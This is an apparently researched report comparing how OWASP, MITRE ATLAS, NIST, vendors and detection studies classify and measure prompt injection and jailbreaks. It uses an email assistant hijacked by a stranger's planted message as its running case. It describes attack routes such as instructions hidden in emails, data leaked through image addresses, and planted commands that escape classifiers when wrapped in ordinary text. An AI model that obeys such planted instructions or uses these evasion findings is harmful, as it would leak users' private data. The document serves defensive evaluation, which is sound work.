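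OWASP's 2026 list also renamed "System Prompt Leakage" to "Hidden Context Exposure" (LLM08:2026) and expanded it to include tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. A user who extracts the email assistant's system prompt therefore commits a prompt injection under LLM01 and causes an exposure under LLM08. NIST also lists the result under its own number, NISTAML.035, "Prompt Extraction". Both schemes treat the leak as something an attack achieves, so researchers who disagree about whether prompt leaking is a third kind of attack could adopt either one.

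OWASP (2025) also released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 security researchers. According to Respan, the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model takes actions, using tools and memory and affecting other systems.

The email assistant is hard to place because it both summarises text, like a component, and sends messages, like an actor. The stranger's email is prompt injection on the first OWASP list and probably "Agent Goal Hijack" (ASI01) on the second. OWASP sensibly advises reading both lists, but this gives the team two OWASP numbers for one email.

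### Two mistaken accounts of the catalogues

Fogel argues in an article that confused terms create security risks, and gives the catalogues as an example, saying that OWASP and ATLAS both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, under LLM01 and AML.T0054 respectively. This is right about OWASP's 2025 list, but in ATLAS AML.T0054 is a separate technique. ATLAS gives each form of prompt injection the parent's number plus a suffix, as in AML.T0051.001, and the three forms that MITRE lists under AML.T0051 don't include jailbreaking.

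The mistake only slightly weakens Fogel's argument, because MITRE's wording for direct injection does overlap with jailbreaking, and a jailbreaker may use an injection. But a reader who relied on the article would expect ATLAS to have one number for both attacks, when it has a separate number for each.

Kontic makes the opposite claim, and the error is more serious. The guide, from February 2026, says that OWASP lists prompt injection and jailbreaking separately as LLM01 and LLM02 "for a reason", and uses this to argue that they need different defences. But OWASP has never listed jailbreaking as LLM02. That entry was Insecure Output Handling in 2023, and Sensitive Information Disclosure in both the edition current when the guide came out and the 2026 edition.

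Kontic would have found better support in OWASP's text than in its numbering. According to the 2025 entry, developers can reduce prompt injection through system prompts and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. So a catalogue can recommend different defences for two attacks it puts in the same category.

### Which controls the stranger's email leads to

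Suppose the company's security team discovers that an email got the assistant to send sales figures to an outsider. In OWASP's 2026 list, this attack falls under LLM01. Coker reports that its central advice is to assume the model will eventually follow a hostile instruction, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026) adds that the edition recommends Willison's "lethal trifecta" as a check before release. The assistant has all three parts of the trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out), so the team should remove at least one.

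That check reduces the danger but doesn't rule out an attack. Fogel, who also contributes to OWASP, says in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) that researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

The team would also need other OWASP entries. Under Excessive Agency, now LLM03, Respan describes an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it, almost exactly like this assistant. The remedy is to remove the sending tool or have ordinary code check each message before it is sent. But in the Superhuman case, data escaped through the address of an image. Invicti (2026), a security company, reports that the 2026 list places software that automatically fetches such outside resources under Improper Output Handling. That entry is LLM10, so a team working down the ranking would reach it last.

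ATLAS classifies the email as AML.T0051.001. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, shows two mitigations for that entry, one of which is "AI Telemetry Logging". Logs can help identify the unsafe text and might show which mailboxes it reached, but they would not stop the next email. Logging is useful to people who investigate attackers, who are also the readers a catalogue of techniques suits best, but a developer who only added logging would leave the sending tool in place.

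NIST's report classifies the email as indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and the theft as a privacy compromise. It has separate sections on mitigations for indirect and direct attacks. Because the index is inconsistent, someone who looks up "Prompt Injection" will find NISTAML.018 first. That section assumes a hostile user, and its recommendations include safety training, checking users' identities and banning those who appear malicious. If the company applied these recommendations to the stranger's email, it could end up investigating the customer who asked for the morning summary.

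No source documents a team making this mistake, and the wrong section would still contain some good advice. In it, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that developers assume a model may leak any sensitive data it can reach, and design their systems accordingly. OWASP gives much the same advice, and following it would have protected the sales figures whichever number the team had started from.

For a weapon request, NIST's guidance would be more useful than OWASP's. NIST's section on direct attacks applies because the attacker is the user. OWASP's limits on tools and data would do little, because the harmful content is in the reply. The company might also be unable to follow OWASP's 2025 advice on jailbreaks if it buys its model from somebody else and cannot retrain it.

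### Where the cross-references succeed and fail

A team could avoid some of these gaps by following an attack from one catalogue to another. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, the agentic list and CWE (the register of software weaknesses). The appendix states which version of each framework it uses, so a later renumbering in another framework won't silently change a mapping.

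OWASP's links to ATLAS help developers get from a broad risk to descriptions of how attackers exploit it. They are less useful for recording individual incidents. An analyst can convert AML.T0051.001, the ATLAS number for indirect prompt injection, to LLM01, but can't recover the ATLAS number from LLM01 alone, because LLM01 also covers direct injections. A company that records only "LLM01" in its incident log can't later count how many attacks came from outsiders.

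Unofficial mappings match LLM01 to different sets of MITRE techniques. jinnu92's *Framework Mapping and Comparison* connects it to AML.T0051 and to AML.T0043, a technique for crafting adversarial data. A crosswalk by mr-akuma instead groups LLM01 and AML.T0051 with AML.T0068, a technique for obscuring prompts. Both mappings are reasonable, but a team's choice between them would change which attacks it thought to test.

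The 2026 appendix has no mapping to NIST AI 100-2, the report that defines these attacks. Two other NIST documents are among the nine, a profile of generative AI risks and the general AI Risk Management Framework. A team that starts from LLM01 must therefore choose between NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.018 itself. OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection did list AI 100-2 among its references. OWASP has also announced a separate Industry Framework Crosswalk, meant to connect its guidance with established security and compliance frameworks.

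MITRE maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques that links attacks to defences through the "artifacts" they affect, such as files and messages. D3FEND includes the prompt injection entries from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, but each has a note that there are no artifacts "(yet)", so defenders cannot follow the links from these attacks to countermeasures.

Even a correct OWASP number can mislead if it lacks a year, because eight of the ten entries moved in 2026. Bugcrowd, a security company, acknowledges the new edition but still presents the 2025 numbers as the current list. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* gets several of the new numbers wrong. For example, its table puts Improper Output Handling sixth, although its text correctly puts it tenth.

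Prompt injection is unaffected because it has always been LLM01, but the entries that cover the email assistant's repairs have had more than one number. If a tester writes "LLM03" to mean the assistant's unnecessary power to send mail, a developer using Bugcrowd's list will look under Supply Chain and check where the model came from.

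## What vendors count as prompt injection in products and test reports

A company that wants to protect the email assistant is more likely to see the term "prompt injection" in a vendor's documents than in a catalogue. These documents include pages for products that promise to stop it and system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. Vendors choose their own categories, so a buyer learns little from a promise or a score without knowing which attacks it covers.

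### One security company's categories

The security software vendor Palo Alto Networks uses "prompt attacks" as its umbrella term and groups the attacks by their results. Goal hijacking makes the application serve the attacker's purpose. Guardrail bypass evades restrictions on what the model may do. Information leakage extracts sensitive data, including the system prompt. An infrastructure attack damages or overloads the underlying systems, for example by asking the model to repeat an instruction 100,000 times.

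These categories do not follow the distinction between jailbreaks and injections. Guardrail bypass includes getting past the model's safety training, the system prompt, or an input filter, so it could cover both a weapon request and a request for school essays. Indirect prompt injection comes under goal hijacking, and Palo Alto Networks says the attacker may be "a malicious end user or a third party", whereas NIST treats attacks by the user as direct. The stranger's email would be both goal hijacking and information leakage.

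A buyer also needs to know which text a product reads. Palo Alto Networks argues that monitoring user inputs and the responses users receive is not enough, and that detection has to extend to retrieved data and tool connections, which would include the stranger's email. But the company ends the same article by recommending several products, and it describes one of them, AI Runtime Security, only as protecting the "entire enterprise application and agent stack" from "AI-specific and foundational network threats". A buyer can't tell from that description whether the product reads tool results.

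Fogel complains about product pages that promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean, but quotes none. Fogel says some of this vagueness is intentional, because simpler terms make marketing easier. Palo Alto Networks' description of AI Runtime Security is an example of the vagueness, but it is weak evidence of a marketing motive, since the company explains direct and indirect attacks at length in the same article. One example is also not enough to tell how common the practice is.

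A broad label suits customers who want one control for every prompt attack, and Palo Alto Networks gives a technical argument for such a control. Attackers often combine techniques and can use the same tricks to break a rule, extract data or misuse a tool, so a guardrail that recognises the tricks may help against all three.

The company's detailed advice differs more by attack. For indirect injection it also recommends access controls on data sources, and for leakage a scan for personal and confidential data. For jailbreaks it recommends regular updates, because a guardrail left unchanged for a few months may already have serious gaps. A vendor could sell all these defenses under one name, but a customer who bought only a filter on the user's messages would have a small part of them.

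### What OpenAI and Anthropic put under each name

OpenAI and Anthropic distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection in their system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has a section on each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak as an attack on the model's refusal training. It calls prompt injection "direct" when it comes from the user and "indirect" when it comes through third-party content. OpenAI also calls the direct kind an "instruction hierarchy" violation.

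Anthropic uses "prompt injection" more narrowly. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, the term covers only indirect injection, so it excludes a customer's attempt to override the developer's rules. Anthropic reports these results under "agentic safety", and its November card still has a section called "Prompt Injection in Agentic Systems", according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

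OpenAI has not always counted attacks by a hostile user as prompt injection either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an update of 3 August 2026 that reports both direct and indirect attacks. Three days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported on new versions of two of the same models. Its section on prompt injection covers only instructions embedded in tool output.

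These differences can change what a score seems to prove. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by a German IT company, reports that Astra repels 99.99 per cent of direct prompt injections. It loosely defines the term as explicit instructions meant to divert the model from its task or disable its protective functions, which would include many jailbreaks. But OpenAI's 99.99 per cent refers to attempts to override the system or the developer, and OpenAI reports jailbreaks separately. A reader who relied on ctsd's definition could conclude that Astra almost never complies with requests for forbidden help, which the test did not measure. There is no sign that anyone bought or deployed anything because of this misreading.

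Jailbreak results are also hard to compare. OpenAI attacks Astra alone, without the filters that protect it in production. One test measures the share of hostile prompts that Astra refuses, using a fixed set written by attacker models about biology, violence and cybersecurity. In another, the attacker converses with Astra and changes strategy in response to its answers. When the attacker has *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

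Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, by contrast, reports that the company found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. The statement appears in a passage about the filters that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks, so it concerns the model together with its safeguards. It does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

### Results that share one label

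OpenAI reports two measurements of Astra's resistance to indirect injection. In the first, Astra withstood an average of 99.79 per cent of attacks by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. In the second, the outside company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time.

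For Anthropic's June 2026 models, Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives a rate of 0.1 per cent at a single attempt for the earlier Mythos Preview on ART, a benchmark of 19 scenarios that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute.

| Test | Who attacks? | Surface | What the figure counts | Result |
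|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct, GPT-6 Astra | The user | System and developer instructions | Attacks withstood | 99.99% |
| OpenAI, indirect, GPT-6 Astra | An outsider | Third-party content read by an agent | Attacks withstood, averaged per query | 99.79% |
| OpenAI, connectors, GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | An outsider | Tool output | Known attacks withstood | 100% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | An outsider | Coding, tool use, computer use | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
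| Digital Applied, on Claude Mythos 5 | An outsider | Coding | Successful attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| ART, Claude Mythos Preview | An outsider | Agents in 19 scenarios | Successes at one attempt | 0.1% |

Two of these rows describe the same model under the same label. Astra failed against 0.21 per cent of attacks in OpenAI's test and in 8.5 per cent of scenarios in Gray Swan's, a rate about 40 times as high. Both figures can be correct, because OpenAI averaged over single queries, while Gray Swan counted a scenario as lost if any of 15 attempts worked. The attacks also came from different sources, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on.

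The route an attack takes into the model can affect the score as much as how attacks are counted. NeuralTrust, a security company, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 against known injections through connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 when the attacks came through function calls. A salesperson could truthfully quote either figure as the model's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI has since retired both tests, saying that recent models score near the maximum on them. That explanation fits Sol's connector score much better than its function-call score.

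### How repeated attempts change a score

Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability *p* and that an attacker makes *n* attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

OpenAI's figures for three models show how quickly this grows. Astra scored 99.79 per cent, a failure rate of 0.21 per cent. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a score equivalent to a 2.87 per cent failure rate, and TechRepublic reports a rate of 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

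| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 3.1% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 35% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 44% | 98% |

A model that scores 97.13 per cent has about a one in three chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts, compared with about one in 30 for a model that scores 99.79 per cent. As TechRepublic notes, OpenAI's percentages measure attacks in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

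The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one attempt's failure does not change the next attempt's chance of success. Real attempts often are not independent. SuperAlign reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 as a desktop agent, where attackers succeeded about 18 per cent of the time with one attempt and nearly 80 per cent of the time with 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 80 per cent by the ninth attempt and reached almost 100 per cent by the 200th.

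One likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks work 22.5 per cent of the time in four scenarios out of five and never work in the fifth. The average success rate for one attempt is then 18 per cent. After 200 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the four weak scenarios but not the fifth, so the success rate is 80 per cent.

Similarly, a stranger who sends the same email to a hundred mailboxes hasn't made a hundred independent attempts, because a model that ignores the email once will probably ignore it again. The attempts of an attacker who learns from each failure aren't independent either, but that attacker may do better than the formula predicts.

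With that caution, the formula can put Astra's two results on roughly the same scale. An 8.5 per cent chance of a breach within 15 independent attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 0.6 per cent per attempt. If some scenarios are harder than others, the true average is higher, because extra attempts on an easy scenario add little. The number of attempts may therefore explain much of the fortyfold gap, but Gray Swan's attacks still seem to have worked nearly three times as often per attempt as GPT-Red's.

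The remaining difference may come from Astra's training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red, and the model became highly resistant to them. OpenAI then extended the method for Astra. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the failure rate in the GPT-Red test fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of 18. In Gray Swan's test it fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a factor of about three and a half after converting both figures to single attempts. These results fit the idea that a model improves most against the attacker used in its training, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

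OpenAI guards against this problem in its fixed jailbreak test by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it kept out of the training data. It describes no such precaution for its injection test.

### Why the vendors cannot be ranked

ctsd uses the 8.5 per cent to rank Astra below Claude Opus 5, which it credits with 4.8 per cent. The ranking is fair only if both models faced the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and comparable safeguards. ctsd also sets Astra's 99.99 per cent for direct attacks against its 8.5 per cent for indirect ones, which makes the contrast look far greater than it is in OpenAI's own tests, where the corresponding scores are 99.99 and 99.79.

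Anthropic's figure of 0.41 per cent for Mythos 5 is about a twentieth of Gray Swan's 8.5 per cent for Astra, but the tests differ too much to justify ranking Mythos 5 far above Astra. Anthropic's figure covers only coding, and the attackers in that test adapted their methods. Gray Swan used a selected set of attacks across coding, tool use and computer use.

The number of attempts makes the comparison harder still. Digital Applied's summary panel puts "0.41%" beside "200 attempts/scenario". This could mean that attackers broke 0.41 per cent of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, which would make the model extremely robust. It could also mean that 0.41 per cent of all attempts succeeded, in which case the formula gives a 56 per cent chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. The second reading is somewhat more likely, because the first requires a test with more than 240 scenarios. In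 a smaller test, even one broken scenario would be more than 0.41 per cent of the total.

Even the name of an outside tester may not identify the test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on "an external benchmark for prompt injection by Gray Swan". Gray Swan has more than one, including ART and the set of 2026 attacks it used on Astra, so a buyer would have to find out which benchmark Anthropic meant before comparing Mythos 5 with Astra.

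Most tests may be too easy for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on that model. Its tasks are long pieces of office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and its attackers try to cause serious damage, such as data theft or ransomware. PromptArmor, a security company, has a commercial reason to present its own test as the hardest. But if the description is accurate, a perfect score for Gemini on another benchmark would show only that the attacks in that benchmark failed.

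### What a buyer has to ask

A company choosing a model or filter for the email assistant can recover most of the missing information with these questions:

- Who is the attacker? A high score against hostile users is no evidence that the assistant will resist a stranger's email.
- Which text does the product inspect? To protect the mailbox, a filter has to read every message that the mailbox tool returns, and read it before the model acts on it.
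- What counts as a successful attack? Some testers may require a completed theft, while others count any sign that the model followed the planted instruction.
- How many attempts did the attackers have, and does the figure give the average per attempt or the chance of at least one success? It may be neither. Palo Alto Networks advertises a success rate of 88 per cent, which is the highest rate for certain attacks against certain models.
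- Who wrote the attacks, could they adapt to the model's replies, and did the vendor train the model on attacks from the same source?
- Which safeguards were running during the test, and will the customer's product have them?
- Which version of the model do the results describe? A newer one isn't always stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI adjusted when both new models refuse high-risk requests after it found that their resistance to jailbreaks had slipped.

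## How a filter's labels decide which attacks it catches

A filter for the email assistant is usually a small classifier trained on examples that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless. The labelling rule therefore determines much of what the filter catches.

### From a definition to a blocked email

Suppose a vendor defines a prompt attack as text that tries to override earlier instructions. Annotators need a rule they can apply to one example at a time, so the vendor asks them to mark text as malicious if it tells the model to disregard what came before. They label many thousands of prompts this way. A training program then adjusts a classifier until its scores roughly match the labels, near 1 for malicious text and near 0 for harmless text. Somebody picks a threshold, and the application blocks any text that scores at or above it.

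The email that asks for the sales figures doesn't tell the model to disregard anything, so the annotators would mark it as harmless. A classifier trained on their labels would give it a low score, and the application would let it through, even though everybody had done their job correctly.

Researchers use different rules to decide which prompts to label as attacks. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a set of 5,441 synthetic prompts and labelled them by the intent of the instruction. A request to reveal the system prompt counts as malicious wherever it appears, while a line in a document asking a human reader to correct a due date counts as harmless. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, took attacks from BIPIA, a public collection of documents with instructions planted in them, but dropped those that only ask for something innocuous, such as a book recommendation,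 on the grounds that a filter is "arguably right to score low" on them. Under the authority definition of Siu and colleagues, even the request for a book recommendation is an injection, because a stranger has no right to give the assistant instructions.

Labels can also change meaning when researchers pool datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets, four of which have "prompt injection" in their names. According to Fomin's own descriptions, three of those four contain jailbreaks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) also drew on several public collections and kept the attacks' original labels. When they had two people sort 150 attacks into six types, the pair agreed on 81 per cent. Two people agreed on whether a prompt was harmless in 199 cases out of 200, but nearly all of those prompts were harmless.

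Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and used the same procedure each time to choose a threshold. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A threshold therefore suits only the trained copy it was chosen for, and a company that reuses it on another copy may get very different results.

### Attacks that look like ordinary requests

Fogel expects filters to recognise jailbreaks more easily than planted instructions. A jailbreak has to work against the model's safety training. A planted instruction meets no such resistance if it fits what the application already does (context); looks as if it belongs in the document, for example in an email signature (format); and has a position and phrasing that draw the model's attention (salience).

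The contrast has exceptions, some of which Fogel concedes. A jailbreaker can ask for a poem that only alludes to the forbidden subject, and a direct injection can look just like a jailbreak. A jailbreak filter might well catch a stranger's clumsy email if it is full of the usual suspicious phrases.

A filter that receives only the text can't separate an attack from a legitimate request when a careful stranger gives both the same wording. The user of the email assistant might type a request to send the September figures to a certain address, and a stranger might put the same sentence in an email. The filter computes the same score both times, so any threshold blocks both or passes both. More training data can't help, since correct labels would mark the sentence as harmless in one example and malicious in another. The filter also needs the sentence's source as input.

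A real email also contains other text, which might give the attack away. Biswas tested this by having three filters score the same commands alone and inside ordinary documents. The filters were ProtectAI's and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The commands had harmless wording but changed what the model would do. Inside documents, the commands scored an average of 0.070 on ProtectAI's filter and 0.005 and 0.003 on Meta's two.

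ProtectAI's filter had scored the same commands 0.523 on their own. To test whether the extra length was responsible, Biswas surrounded them with 600 characters of either coherent text or meaningless padding. The average score was 0.007 with the coherent text and 0.600 with the padding. Placing a command inside an innocent document evidently made that filter classify the command as innocent too.

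These results support Fogel's prediction, but they don't show that wording fully explains the scores. The larger Prompt Guard 2 also gave commands with harmful wording an average score of only 0.105 when the commands stood alone.

### Prompt Guard drops a label

Meta released the first Prompt Guard in July 2024 as a free filter small enough to run before every call to a language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two kinds of attack that the filter detects, "direct jailbreaks" and "indirect prompt injections". According to its model card, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the filter labels each text as benign, injection or jailbreak.

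"Jailbreak" meant an explicit attempt to override the system prompt or the model's training. Meta's example is a user who tells the model to ignore its instructions and reveal the system prompt, which Willison would call a prompt injection. "Injection" meant text that seems to contain "out of place" commands or any instructions directed at a language model, such as a line on a web page that asks the model to recommend one product above all others.

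Meta advised developers to act only on the jailbreak label for text from users, because users need freedom in how they talk to the application. For text from third parties, it advised acting on both labels, because such text shouldn't contain instructions to a model and can harm the user if it does. The filter can't tell who wrote a request for the sales figures when the wording is identical, but the developer knows which texts came from the mailbox and can apply the stricter rule to them.

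The arrangement depends on developers understanding that "injection" doesn't mean "attack". In a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Model classifies everything as unsafe*, one participant explained that the filter would label nearly all typical chatbot prompts as injections, but that the label applied only to third-party text, so these prompts still counted as safe when they came from a user. The same person questioned a dataset that someone else had tested, suggesting it might use "a very different definition of jailbreak". Another participant later complained that the filter marked "How do clouds form in the sky?" as an injection. The label was accurate by Meta's definition, since a question to a chatbot is an instruction directed at a language model.

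In a second discussion, *Model is extremely sensitive to the word "ignore"*, a user asked what further processing would show that a flagged string was safe. That depends on the application and on who supplied the string, and the label includes neither.

In 2025 Meta replaced the scheme with just two labels, benign and malicious (*Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, 2025). A text is malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, even if it is harmless or unlikely to work. Meta dropped the injection label because the goal of detecting any text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident was "too broad to be useful". Meta's *PromptGuard 2* describes the new scope even more narrowly, as "solely" the detection of explicit jailbreaking techniques.

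The filter is now simpler to use because each label means the same thing for every source, and the cloud question should no longer cause an alarm. The detection rate on Meta's private English jailbreak test also rose, from 21.2 per cent for version 1 to 97.5 per cent for the larger version 2, with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts. But Meta credits a new training objective for this, so it isn't evidence that merging the labels helped.

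The deployer loses the separate, stricter check on third-party text. The product recommendation used as an example of the old injection label is benign under the new rule, because it doesn't try to override anything. A developer could still set a lower threshold for email than for user messages, but that helps little if the planted commands score close to zero, as they did in Biswas's test.

Version 2 still catches many planted instructions. Meta reports that the larger version 2 model prevented 81.2 per cent of attacks on the AgentDojo tests while slightly reducing the agent's usefulness, compared with 67.6 per cent for version 1 and 22.2 per cent for ProtectAI's filter. Many of the attacks in those tests probably contain the explicit wording that version 2 is trained to recognise.

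Meta gives the remaining attacks to a different tool. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) calls Prompt Guard 2 a "universal jailbreak detector" and pairs it with AlignmentCheck, an auditor that inspects the agent's reasoning. The table of risks in Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* includes a travel website's reply that asks an agent to send the customer's passport scans to complete the booking. Meta assigns this example only to AlignmentCheck, which checks whether the agent's actions differ from what the user wanted. That check uses information that isn't in the text of the attack.

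Developers who read only Meta's guide could miss this division of labour. The guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, describes the removal of the injection label as "a simplification", says the filter detects both prompt injection and jailbreaking, and recommends it as a "drop-in replacement" for version 1 in all uses. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* says the filter detects "direct prompt injection attempts". A company that had used the injection label to check incoming email would have lost that check by following the guide. No source documents this happening to a company.

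### Fomin's test on unfamiliar data

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, wanted to know how well filters handle attacks from sources absent from their training data. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, of which 47 per cent are malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, planted instructions, attempts to extract secrets and plain requests for harmful content, along with harmless questions and real emails from the energy company Enron.

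Fomin's own filter is a probe on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, like those that Ye and colleagues used. Fomin first tested it in the usual way, by shuffling all the data, training on most of it and testing on the rest. Fomin then repeated the test, each time leaving one dataset out of training and testing the probe on that dataset.

He measured the results by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 with datasets left out. The share of attack and harmless prompt pairs that it ranked wrongly therefore rose 22-fold, from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. On three other language models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5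 percentage points.

One possible reason is that a probe can learn to recognise where a prompt comes from instead of what makes it an attack. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five only harmless text, so knowing that a prompt comes from one of them reveals whether it is an attack. Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6 per cent of the time. But Fomin does not attribute the whole drop to these shortcuts, because removing the 14 he had identified barely changed the results. Seven standard methods for improving performance on unfamiliar data also failed to close the gap.

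Fomin then compared the probe with other filters. The table gives detection rates by attack type, followed by the false positive rate. Llama Guard is Meta's filter for harmful content, and the "judge" is Llama-3.1-8B instructed to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe.

| Filter | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
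| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 6.8% |

Deepset's filter catches almost every attack because it flags almost every prompt, including four out of five harmless ones. ProtectAI's is much more selective and misses 92 per cent of the indirect injections. It also scores zero on harmful requests, mostly because Fomin's label "malicious" covers more than prompt injection. The label includes plain requests for things like a weapon recipe, which a prompt-injection filter can reasonably pass because they contain no trick and no planted instruction.

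The probe seems to do best overall, but it raises more false alarms than any filter except Deepset's. With its threshold tightened to match Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, it caught only 20.4 per cent of jailbreaks and 20.5 per cent of indirect injections, well below Prompt Guard 2 on both. This contradicts Fomin's introductory summary, which puts the probe ahead on indirect attacks when false positive rates match.

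The averages also hide a high false-positive rate on email. When the Enron emails were left out of training, the probe flagged 17.4 per cent of them, compared with 0.4 per cent of the harmless prompts in one of the other datasets. A company that used the probe to filter the assistant's email could lose about one ordinary message in six.

AUC has a similar weakness, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In a private test, Prompt Guard 1 had an AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2 per cent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

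### How the mix of attacks changes the score

A vendor could report all the attacks in such a test as one detection rate for "prompt attacks". If a share *w* of the attacks are harmful requests and the rest are indirect injections, Llama Guard's combined rate is

*D* = 97.4*w* + 27.4(1 − *w*)

If 90 per cent of the attacks are harmful requests and 10 per cent are indirect injections, the filter catches 87.66 + 2.74, or 90.4 per cent, of them. With the proportions reversed, it catches 9.74 + 24.66, or 34.4 per cent. Its detection rate for each type of attack is the same in both cases.

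The mix of attacks in a test set can also reverse the ranking of two filters. Prompt Guard 2 would score 36.8 per cent on the first set, far below Llama Guard, and 37.2 per cent on the second, slightly above it. Llama Guard scores higher whenever harmful requests make up more than about 14 per cent of the attacks. A buyer worried about instructions planted in strangers' emails should ask for the rate on planted instructions alone and ignore the combined figure.

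### What other tests of these filters found

Biswas found a larger difference between attack types than Fomin did. Each filter used the same threshold in every test, set to flag 1 per cent of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset. The table shows the share of attacks each filter missed. The planted harmful content consists of scams and misinformation, while the planted commands tell the model to do things like encode or translate its answer.

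| Filter | Jailbreaks | Planted harmful content | Planted commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 99 per cent of jailbreaks in Biswas's test but only 48.5 per cent in Fomin's. The two tests used different jailbreak datasets, and Biswas set a very low threshold of 0.004. At that threshold, the filter also flagged 16.6 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4 per cent in Fomin's test.

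A missed attack matters only if the model follows its instructions. Biswas ran the planted instructions on two small language models, which followed 41 and 43 per cent of them. Of the instructions the models followed, ProtectAI's filter had missed about two thirds and the larger Prompt Guard 2 between 53 and 60 per cent. The two models had no other protection and are much weaker than current ones, which may resist more of these attacks.

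ProtectAI's filter caught 8.0 per cent of indirect injections in Fomin's test but 78.9 per cent in Akhi's, where it flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the harmless prompts. The results probably differ because the tests used different kinds of attack. Akhi's planted instructions ask the model to do things like reveal its system prompt or disable its filtering, which sound like attacks wherever they appear. Fomin's include emails from a contest in which people tried to get attacks past an assistant's defences. Both researchers call their category "indirect injection", so a buyer who saw only that name could not predict which result to expect. Akhi also confirmed the problem with Deepset's filter, which flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts.

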